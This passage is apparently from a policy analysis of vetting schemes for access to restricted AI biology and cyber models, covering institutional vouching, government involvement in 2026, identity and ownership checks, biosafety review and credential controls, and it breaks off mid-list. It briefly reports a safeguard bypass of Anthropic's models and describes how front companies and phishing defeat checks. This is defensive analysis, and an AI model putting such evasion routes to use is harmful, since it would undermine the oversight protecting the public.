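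In the second layer, the host screens the tool's output using the same imperfect methods that Feldman and colleagues criticize, but a match prompts a person to review the case instead of automatically blocking the output. If someone developing an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, the reviewer sees that this fits the declared purpose and lets the work continue. If someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes generates the same sequences, the reviewer investigates further.

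In the third layer, the host watches for patterns over time, such as repeated flagged outputs or use that doesn't match the stated research. When enough of these signals accumulate to cross a threshold, they trigger a review, and a person has to approve any suspension.

Users who break the rules would lose access. Institutions that repeatedly vouch for such users could lose access for all their users. Hosts would also share their exclusion lists, so that someone barred from one tool could not move to another.

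Human review deals well with false alarms but does much less about missed threats, because no reviewer sees a design so new that the screening finds no match. The third layer also relies partly on flags from the second. Feldman and colleagues distrust filters mainly because of novel designs, and against these their scheme therefore depends heavily on institutions having vouched for the right people.

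### Would institutions accept the responsibility?

*Know Your Scientist* is a proposal, and nobody has reported a trial of it. Feldman and colleagues think hosts could adopt it immediately, without new laws, because institutions already vet the researchers they hire and review their work for safety and ethics. They expect it to add little work, perhaps a single request per researcher. They also argue that few people outside institutions need these tools, because a biological design is of little practical use until someone tests it in a laboratory.

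Their best evidence that institutions can do the vetting is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. Each institution registers with the government, appoints responsible officials and controls who can reach the materials. This suggests that universities and companies can do this work.

However, federal law backs that program. An institution that wants to work with a listed pathogen has to register, and the Department of Justice helps assess the security risk of the individuals involved. A voluntary scheme for AI tools would have neither the legal duty nor the government's background checks. Banks, the other model for the proposal, mostly ignored their reporting duties until regulators began to punish them. The precedents therefore support vouching backed by law much better than voluntary vouching.

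A university might also not want the job. It would gain access for its researchers, but it would have to pay staff to review requests and take some of the blame if one of its people did something terrible. Feldman and colleagues write that institutions that vouch "implicitly accept responsibility" for their vetting. A university's lawyers would presumably want that responsibility defined before the university signed anything. Some universities might then defeat the purpose of vetting by refusing to vouch for anyone working on pathogens, and others by approving every employee who asked.

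A department head knows some things that a developer doesn't, such as whether a scientist really works on influenza and whether the planned experiment makes sense. But the department head doesn't see what the scientist types into the model. Feldman and colleagues recognize this and make the host responsible for monitoring. The host may then assume that the university checked the person, while the university assumes that the host will catch anything bad.

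The threat to cut off a whole institution may not be very credible. A large university could have hundreds of researchers using a tool, nearly all of them innocent, and a commercial host would lose a major customer. A smaller penalty would probably work better. For example, the host could stop relying on the university's vetting for a year and vet each of its researchers individually.

Sponsorship seems like the weakest part of the plan. Many outsiders would struggle to find a sponsor, because an institution has little to gain from taking responsibility for them. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is a useful signal of risk, but in practice institutions might more often refuse because their research office is busy.

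Developers already use milder forms of vouching. For its free and discounted Claude plan for scientists, Anthropic verifies the principal investigator who runs a lab, and that person can then add the lab's researchers. The stakes are low because the plan does not unlock restricted biology capabilities. In Anthropic's cyber program, where the stakes are higher, an approved institution's administrators similarly decide who gets access. *Know Your Scientist* proposes that institutions also judge each person's project and lose their own standing if they judge badly.

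Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution and that their scheme would not fully prevent this. Vouching is a particularly poor defense here, since the front institution would be vouching for its own staff. The scheme also lets each host decide when to hold reviews, how to handle appeals and exactly what criteria to use for trusting an institution. Appeals would need more attention if hosts shared their exclusion lists, because one host's mistake could then shut a scientist out of every major tool.

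### A shared vetting body

If every developer vets separately, an institution has to submit much the same documents to each of them, and small developers have to build review teams they can hardly afford. A shared body would remove much of this duplication. It would also have no product to sell, although it might have its own conflict of interest if it was funded by fees from applicants.

Security is another reason for developers to share a single vetting body. Suppose five developers offer similar models and each independently catches 80% of malicious applicants. An attacker who applies to all five has about a 67% chance of getting past at least one. If a single body also caught 80%, the attacker's chance would be 20%. The real difference would be smaller, because paperwork that fools one reviewer will often fool the next. However, if the shared body wrongly refused a legitimate lab, the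 lab would have nowhere else to go.

This arrangement is the least developed of the four. In early 2026, shortly after NTI published its framework for biological tools, Jaime Yassif wrote that NTI would next define risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. A demonstration would be valuable because the framework has had no practical test. But Yassif did not say who would run the platform or whether it would vet users for several developers at once.

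CEPI is planning something closer to a shared system for its own tools. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine is meant to be an AI platform that speeds up vaccine development, from tracking pathogens to preparing regulatory submissions. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe a platform whose users around the world, including researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers, would face stricter checks for riskier data and tools. The platform would combine tools from different developers, so one access system would cover them all. CEPI would use the same system to protect clinical records, human genomes and proprietary designs, which would spread the cost of running it. Technical development has just begun.

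CEPI has thought more than most about who would trust the vetters. It discussed this with international experts in November 2025 and again in March 2026, at a workshop in Nairobi it hosted with the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Africa. Participants wanted judgments about who counts as a trusted user or legitimate institution to depend on context and be consistent with equitable access. They also wanted oversight to be representative, transparent and trusted. Carter and Olsen add that CEPI needs to define clear, objective criteria in advance for every level of access.

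These conditions are sensible, but they conflict with each other. A requirement to have a biosafety committee is clear and objective, yet it could exclude a competent public health lab in a country where such committees are rare. The signals Feldman and colleagues suggest, such as US federal funding, would be even worse for a lab in Nairobi. Reviewers who can make exceptions can treat that lab fairly, but they can also favor people they know. One compromise would be to decide in advance what an institution has to show, such as independent review of its dangerous experiments, and to accept different kinds of evidence for it.

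Even with a shared body, developers would have to monitor how customers use their models and tell the body when an approved institution misbehaved. Customers who value confidentiality might not like that.

### The US government's role in 2026

Governments have information that companies, universities and nonprofits don't. An intelligence agency may know that a small biotech company is a front for a foreign weapons program. Governments can also search criminal records and prosecute people who lie to them. In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use the strongest American models, although it hasn't made clear how much control it wants.

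On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would work together to select those partners, which amounts to joint vetting. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

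Ten days later the government took a much less targeted approach. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

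According to press reports, a US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way to bypass the models' safeguards and access their full cybersecurity capabilities. On June 26 the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards. Anthropic restored access the next day.

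The June 12 letter was a crude form of vetting. It sorted people by nationality, so it would have stopped a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Its legal basis was also new, as Mayer Brown notes, because the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

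OpenAI also limited a release that month. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to the analysis firm Stratfor, OpenAI said the government should not routinely control access this way over the long term. The government gave the go-ahead for the broad release in July.

Accounts differ on how far the government then went. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programs. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. CNBC relied on two unnamed people. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies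 take part voluntarily.

Two of the US government's roles are better documented because Anthropic has described them. The company enrolled the first users of its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the government. In September, Anthropic said that only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point, and that it was coordinating with the government to admit more domestic and foreign partners. Government reviewers also help examine every application for Specialized Access, the top cyber tier. Anthropic sets no target time for these decisions, and it has not said whether the government can veto an applicant or only advises.

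### Licensing without published rules

Critics from different political camps have called this effectively a licensing system. In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* described it as a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, objected that Congress had never authorized it and that the government had published no rules for it.

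After officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, they showed it to participating companies but still did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that it was still unavailable. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know who would count as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had asked officials to publish the framework, and noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

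Secret criteria for choosing partners also invite favoritism. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that makes the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the current arrangement the public might not find out if it did. The executive order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company left off a list could not rely on the order to challenge the decision.

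The government replies that the framework is voluntary. On the secrecy, an official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the June letter before a House committee in July. He testified that the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and required no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

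Some outside observers see merit in the approach. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the plan for a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous, and calls it a stronger basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. A government that believes a model's safeguards have failed also cannot wait months for Congress to act. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, provided it must disclose its actions and courts can review them.

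The claim that the system is voluntary is the least convincing part of this defense. At the same hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A company that had just watched Anthropic lose its two best products for more than two weeks would probably take that as a threat.

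The case for secrecy is stronger for the exact cyber test than for the general criteria for a trusted partner. Publishing the test might help a developer stay just under the threshold, or reveal to foreign militaries what the United States worries about. The criteria could be public even if the list of partners were not. Anthropic already publishes the evidence it wants from a Red Team applicant, and there is no obvious sign that this has made its reviews useless.

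Government involvement seems most useful for spotting front institutions, which neither vouching nor a company's own checks handle well. That would justify a fairly narrow role, in which the developer sends officials the names of applicants for its most dangerous tiers and they reply by a deadline if they know a reason to refuse. This arrangement would work less well for foreign applicants. The US government may know little about a vaccine lab in Kenya, and the lab would have almost no way to influence the government's decision.

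## Confirming the identity of the institution and the applicant

Vetters must first establish who is applying. The two main ways to cheat are to impersonate a real institution, such as a well-known university, and to apply through a front company, which is a real company registered to get access. Identity checks are fairly good at catching impersonators but poor at catching front companies, whose paperwork is mostly genuine.

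### From the company register to the cloud account

Developers usually check that the institution legally exists. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks an organization for its legal name, address and business registration number. A match with an official register shows that the company exists, but not that the applicant has any connection to it, because anyone can copy the details from a public register. It also doesn't show that the company does any work. *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that people can set up a shell company (one with a legal identity but no real business) within days for a few hundred dollars. Their later book of the same name describes a small house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that served as the formal address of 2,000 companies.

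The developer also checks that the applicant is a real person. Anthropic requires a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. The applicant must have the physical document in hand, which should stop someone who has only a stolen picture of a passport. Anthropic rejects scans, photocopies, mobile driver's licenses and employee badges. OpenAI similarly requires a government ID check and "basic business information" from anyone who submits *Request access*, its GPT-Rosalind form. A successful check shows that a real person took part, but not what that person wants or whether someone else is paying them.

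A team with Red Team Access can have 75 users, but in its instructions Anthropic asks only the applicant for ID, so the institution has to know who the other 74 are.

The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in the verification process for Daybreak, its trusted access program for cybersecurity. The company removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologized and invited those users to apply again. People who fail the check have little recourse, since OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. Explaining a failed check might help forgers, but it would also help honest applicants correct mistakes.

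Developers mostly rely on email to check that the applicant works at the institution. Anthropic tells organizations to apply from an account on their own email domain if they have one. Applying this way proves that the applicant controls a mailbox there. But a university may give mailboxes to students and visitors as well as virologists, so an address is weak evidence of someone's job. An attacker might also register a similar-looking domain or steal an employee's password.

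OpenAI has a stricter check in a separate program, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which does not unlock restricted biology. Applicants must be research faculty or postdocs and have published relevant work in the past three years. A publication record is much harder to fake than an email address, but a rule like this would exclude many scientists in industry, who may publish little.

An employee may still lack the authority to act for the institution. A postdoc could apply in a university's name without the university knowing. Anthropic accepts only one cyber application per organization, and it must come from an owner or administrator of the organization's account. OpenAI lets any verified member with authority to represent the organization apply for GPT-Rosalind. After the reviews, a verified owner or administrator must separately accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorize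 activation. OpenAI's arrangement seems slightly better because, if the applicant and the person who authorizes activation are different people, at least two people at the institution know about the request.

Neither arrangement proves legal authority. "Owner" is a role in the software, and the person who has it may be a lab manager with a credit card but no authority to sign contracts for the university. Anthropic asks for more information when a security firm wants to use Claude for its own customers, including the name and title of a company officer who signs off. It is not obvious why a firm that wants to develop exploits internally should have to provide less.

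The developer then has to give access to the right account. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its developer console account as separate organizations, and approval of one does not cover the other. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must link their cloud accounts. They enter the account's identifier, and an administrator runs a command or creates a verification role inside the account. This is technically the strongest of the checks because only an administrator can complete it. It proves that the applicant controls the account, but not that the account belongs to the institution in the registration papers.

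These facts can all be true without belonging to the same applicant. For example, a fraudster could combine a real company's registration number with their own passport and cloud account. Anthropic partly guards against this by asking that the name on any evidence match the organization or person it is verifying. It also prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registries, to screenshots and LinkedIn profiles. A developer could catch many remaining impersonators by finding the institution's phone number itself and calling to ask whether the institution knows about the application, but neither company lists this step.

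### Outside identity checkers and privacy

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, a company that checks identities for many online services. A specialist company can learn to recognize documents from far more countries than a developer's own staff could, and the developer doesn't have to store passport images. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI's check for individual security researchers also uses signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

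The privacy objection is that applicants must give a passport and a picture of their face to a company they did not choose. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 Persona files openly accessible online. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the files showed Persona could perform 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad press in 14 categories, such as terrorism and espionage.

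Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were front-end code that users' devices already receive, and that clients choose which of the 269 checks they need. Persona's own *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) found that the exposure affected no customer data or backend systems. This response is reasonable on the leak but does less to address the broader objection, because an applicant may not know which checks the developer ordered.

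A 2025 theft from a different supplier, 5CA, is more worrying. Hackers got the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat platform. According to Discord, the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. This suggests that even if a company promises to delete IDs soon after checking them, people whose checks fail may be less well protected, because they have to send their documents to someone else to appeal.

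Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for example during an appeal, but do not copy the images. Anthropic's contracts let its partners use the data only for verification and fraud prevention, and Anthropic says it does not train models on the data. Anthropic decides how long the records are kept, but its help page does not specify the period.

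Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that some users will move to developers that don't ask for ID, or run their own models. This seems to be a bigger problem for ordinary chatbots than for institutional programs, where perhaps one or two people per institution have to show a passport and the institution gets something valuable in return.

### Country, sanctions and ownership

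Once a developer has names, it can compare them with government lists. OpenAI has used Persona to screen new signups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists across more than 220 countries and territories, according to Biometric Update. False matches are a serious problem at that scale. In Persona's case study *OpenAI automatically screens millions of users globally each month*, an OpenAI product lead called minimizing them "really critical." If the system wrongly flagged just 0.1% of people, that would be 1,000 people in every million signups. A trusted access program has far fewer applicants, so it can use stricter matching and have a person review every match. But sanctions lists include only people and companies that a government has already identified.

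Developers also screen by country. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic's terms exclude some countries, including China. A company can avoid a simple country rule by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that companies from unsupported regions were doing this, and extended the ban to organizations controlled by owners in those regions, wherever the organizations operate. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

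Anthropic justified the rule by saying that the law in such places can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder noted that the rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through cloud services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it as the first such limit by an American AI company and put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue, which is enough to suggest that the loophole mattered.

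The percentage can mislead when there are several layers of ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of an American biotech firm. Multiplying the percentages gives the Chinese company a 36% stake in the biotech firm, which is under the threshold, even though it can outvote everyone else at both levels. Anthropic's broader wording about control would cover this case, but Anthropic would first have to learn who owns the holding company. Anthropic does not include owners' names in the information it asks organizations to have ready. It may look them up elsewhere, but ownership records are often poor.

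### Why owners are hard to find

Banks have to identify a company's beneficial owners, but these owners can hide behind other companies or behind people paid to sign papers. This is common in large crimes. The blog post *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) cites a review of 213 major corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

The book describes how Thai special forces seized a plane in December 2009 that was carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. A New Zealand shell company had hired the plane. The company's only director, Lu Zhang, worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland and earned fifteen dollars for each document she signed. A court convicted her of giving false addresses but found that she knew nothing of the other crimes. When the book came out in 2014, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

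Apart from the false address, this company might have passed the checks described above. It legally existed, and its director was a real person who held that position and could sign for it. A passport and a selfie would have confirmed who Lu Zhang was without revealing whom she worked for.

Official registers don't solve this problem. In 2012, Findley and colleagues knew of only one company register, in Jersey, that held information on beneficial owners. Britain and the European Union later promoted public ownership registers, but Findley, Gullo and colleagues observed in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022) that these had no way to verify what people declared. The British register at the time included entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX.

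International rules require that authorities be able to trace a company's real owners. Police can investigate, but their powers mostly stop at the border, and they can't recover information that nobody collected. In practice, tracing owners depends on corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell companies, collecting proof of identity.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers did this. Their team posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. In each email, the team asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the provider needed, and stressed confidentiality.

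The researchers randomly varied the emails. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the international rules, threatened penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

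A provider complied fully if it asked for a notarized or certified copy of a government photo ID. Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and did not ask for any in 22%. The table shows results for the international sample as shares of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | Emails sent | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified photo ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
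| Baseline | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Mentioned the rules | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentioned penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offered extra money | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Providers were less likely to answer the corruption email, but those who did were no more careful. The terrorism email made an anonymous company harder to get. On average, an ordinary customer had to approach about 12 providers to get an offer that required no ID, while the supposed terrorist financier had to approach between 18 and 19. Contacting the extra providers would delay a determined criminal by perhaps an afternoon.

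Contrary to what most people would expect, anonymous offers were easiest to get in rich countries. A customer had to approach about 25 providers in tax havens to get one, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. In the separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 providers asked for notarized documents.

Many providers never replied, but most of them were probably not turning away a suspicious customer. When the researchers sent them a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90% ignored that too.

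The researchers did not buy any companies, so some providers might have asked for ID before completing a sale. The first round of emails is old, but a second round in 2020–21 found no improvement. The share of inquiries that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real.

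### What this means for AI developers

A registration number is very weak protection against a front company, because an attacker can get a genuine number without telling anyone who they are. Developers also shouldn't treat registration in a rich country as a sign of safety. In the experiment, many American providers offered an anonymous company and no Cayman Islands provider did, even though an American company may look more respectable.

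There is also a risk that vetting teams working through a checklist will ignore obvious warning signs, as the providers did. An official of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules, complained in 2019 that banks' checks too often become "a tick-box process". AI developers have more to lose than someone who sells shell companies for a few hundred dollars, and a live selfie is harder to fake than a scanned passport. But a reviewer with a long queue and a two-day target might still ignore warning signs.

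Several countries that regulate providers had near-perfect records. In the United States, where most providers had no such regulation, mentioning that the tax authority enforced the rules cut the share of emails that got an offer without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. So document checks can work if someone audits the people who do them. For its most dangerous tiers, a developer could ask for the names and IDs of an institution's beneficial owners, as banks do. It should also ask for evidence that takes years to build up, such as a working laboratory with a safety record.

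OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its additional identification requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A developer could test how much misuse its requirements do prevent. It could hire outsiders to register a few dozen small companies, give some of them obvious warning signs and apply for access, then count how many its reviewers approve.

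## Judging biosafety and security controls

A genuine institution can still be a bad place for a dangerous capability, because its scientists may be careless with pathogens or its staff may share a password that a thief could steal. Once a reviewer knows who is applying, they need to find out how well the institution controls its laboratories, people and computers.

In biology, reviewers check both biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing deliberate misuse, such as the theft of a virus from a freezer). An AI developer has reason to check both too, because a design or protocol from an AI model is mostly harmless until someone carries it out in a laboratory, and in a well-run laboratory other people may notice a dangerous plan and object.

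### What a biosafety reviewer looks for

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*. Level 2 is for agents of moderate risk, such as salmonella, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for any step that might create infectious droplets. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the ventilation draws air into the room to keep contaminated air from leaking out. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus, and staff usually wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

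A laboratory's biosafety level should match its work. An applicant who plans to grow a deadly airborne virus in a level 2 laboratory is either confused or reckless. But a higher level doesn't make an institution a safer customer, because a level 4 laboratory also has the most dangerous materials and the people who know how to use them. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), written for research funders, notes that classifications vary between countries, so a reviewer also has to find out what a level means where the laboratory is.

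The reviewer then looks for an institutional biosafety committee, which examines experiments before they begin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires one at institutions it funds that work with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. Institutions must register the committee and report changes every year, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of current and proposed rules. A developer could therefore ask NIH whether a university has a committee.

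That may change under a new policy that NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes. The policy would cover all biohazards and reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research. NIH would approve each institution's written assurance of compliance for four years at a time, and institutions would list the committee's members on their own websites. An approved assurance would give a reviewer better evidence than a registration does, but the member list would be weaker evidence than it is now because a front company can also put names on a website.

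Institutions also have to report serious accidents to NIH, and anyone can request these reports under the Freedom of Information Act. But a university that has reported several accidents may be safer than one that has reported none, because it may be more honest about them.

NTI advises funders to find out whether a qualified biosafety officer has approved both the facilities and the proposed work, how experienced the safety staff are, and whether they have their own budget. An officer who spends only a few hours a week on biosafety and works for the scientist under review is unlikely to block a project.

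An institution that has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program must supply its own proof of registration, because the government doesn't publish the names of registered institutions. Other countries may have no equivalent of NIH or the select agent program, so the most useful document from institutions there may be a certificate for ISO 35001, a 2019 international standard for managing biological risk. To meet it, an organization must identify its hazards, make particular people responsible for them, train its staff, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. A certificate shows that an outside auditor found such a system in place, but it gives little information about any one experiment.

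### Review of dual-use research

A laboratory can follow every safety rule while making a virus more contagious. Institutions therefore review dual-use research separately to assess whether someone could use the results to cause harm. In July 2026 the US government replaced its 2024 rules for these reviews with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

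The earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, as the training provider CITI Program explains. Now scientists who want federal money must consider, for any biological agent, whether the work could seriously harm society by doing one of seven things:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
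- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The government will not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. If such an outcome is only possible, a federal review body must examine the project before an agency can fund it. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the work falls under the policy. The institution must appoint a contact person to certify its applications and a review entity of at least five experts with no stake in the research they review.

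A developer should be cautious about using this policy as a test. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities, so a well-run university might not yet have one that meets the new rules. The policy is also unclear about which institutions need one. CITI Program notes that one section covers only institutions with potentially dangerous research, while another covers every institution with federal life-science funding. A company without federal money can lawfully have no review entity.

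The seven outcomes would also be poor grounds for automatic refusal. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, a society of American microbiologists, objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down such research would weaken the response to outbreaks. Vaccine researchers, for example, often need to know how a virus might escape immunity.

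### NTI's checklist applied to one applicant

The most convenient list of what to ask for comes from NTI (2018), which predates the current AI programs. It proposed a "seal of approval" for scientists who follow good biosecurity practice. Companies that sell DNA, collections that share pathogen samples, and journals could require the seal before giving anyone access to their services. AI developers are in a similar position because they also decide who can use their services.

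NTI's *Biosecurity Seal of Approval* is a chart of possible requirements for institutions that work with especially dangerous pathogens or do one of seven "experiments of concern", such as making a pathogen more transmissible. NTI drew it up to guide a working group and pilot projects. Suppose that a company developing a live influenza vaccine applies for a less restricted model. A reviewer could turn the main items of the chart into requests like these:

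| NTI's requirement | What the vaccine company could show | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A biosafety and biosecurity committee that decides whether risky experiments proceed | Minutes in which the committee approved the vaccine project | A scientist starts dangerous work that no colleague has examined |
| A plan to reduce the risk of each experiment of concern | The plan for adapting the virus to new cells | The vaccine strain accidentally becomes more dangerous |
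| A current inventory of dangerous pathogens | The date and result of the last count | Someone steals a sample and nobody notices |
| DNA orders only from suppliers that screen them | Names of suppliers | An employee quietly orders a pathogen's genes |
| Review before publication | The written procedure and a past decision | A paper gives attackers a recipe |
| Regular training in biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research | Attendance records | Staff make mistakes or don't recognize a dangerous result |
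| Annual reliability screening of staff with access to dangerous agents | The policy and the date of the last round | An employee becomes a risk after being hired |

The chart doesn't rank these items or set a passing score. NTI's later guidance for funders is clearer about what to do when something is missing. If a research group has no biosecurity plan, for example, the funder can help it write one, but the work should not go ahead while critical risks remain. A developer could similarly offer a lower access tier until the institution fixes the problem.

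Some requirements would be excessive for AI access. The reliability screening includes drug tests, psychological checks and a structured yearly interview. NTI's source is a policy from Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, which has biosafety level 4 labs. Such screening may be reasonable for people who handle Ebola virus, but someone who only wants help analyzing protein structures would probably choose another model to avoid it.

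A less obvious requirement is that researchers should not use pathogen DNA where DNA from a harmless organism would do. This makes dangerous work easier to notice and could also reduce false positives from safeguard classifiers.

The 2018 paper left open whether the seal should apply to a person, a laboratory or a whole institution, but suggested that in universities it would often work best for single laboratories. This seems right for AI access too, because a university can have an excellent committee and still have a research group that avoids it.

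### What OpenAI asks about people

A good laboratory can still employ someone dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. He had legitimate access to anthrax, and his employer would presumably have passed most of the checks above, so insider risk is a separate question.

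Organizations that want OpenAI's mainline models for biology must confirm on a form that they have policies and channels for reporting misconduct, "baseline insider risk controls", and a named person who monitors insider threats and oversees access to the program. OpenAI's examples of these controls are periodic access reviews, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks "where appropriate".

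These controls address slightly different problems. Colleagues may be the first to notice that someone is behaving strangely, and an anonymous channel lets a technician report a supervisor without risking their job. Access reviews find people who moved to another project months ago but still have access. Separation of duties prevents an administrator from both adding an accomplice and approving the addition. Background checks can find a criminal record, but they don't help against a first-time offender. Naming one person to be responsible for monitoring reduces the chance that the research office and the IT department each assume the other is doing it.

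During GPT-Rosalind's research preview, OpenAI published similar principles and added several about access. The institution should admit only people with a defined, approved need, give them no more permission than their work requires, and remove access promptly when that need ends. The first two rules leave fewer accounts to misuse or steal. Prompt removal mainly protects against people who leave on bad terms and still have a working login. These rules matter more now that the program has grown. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the preview ended in September and eligible organizations worldwide can now get access.

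The main weakness is that the demands are vague. OpenAI doesn't say how quickly an institution must revoke access for it to count as "timely", or how often it should review access. A university that takes a month to close a former employee's account could honestly certify that it meets the principles.

### What Anthropic asks about logins, keys and devices

Anthropic's requirements for its cyber tiers are more specific, and most of them protect against outsiders who steal a credential. Institutions with Defense Access must currently use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days.

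Multi-factor login requires a password and something else, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough. An attacker can sometimes get around this with a fake login page. The victim types the password and code, and the attacker immediately enters both on the real site. Phishing-resistant login prevents this by using a security key or passkey that works only with the real site's address.

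An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use it. Programmers sometimes publish keys by accident along with their code. If the institution replaces a key every seven days, old leaked keys become useless, but a thief who finds the current key at a random moment still has three and a half days on average before it stops working. An attacker with an automated program can do a lot in that time.

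From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the service it runs on and receives a temporary token. This leaves no permanent key for a programmer to leak, but an attacker who takes over the machine can still request tokens.

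Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login, along with several other controls:
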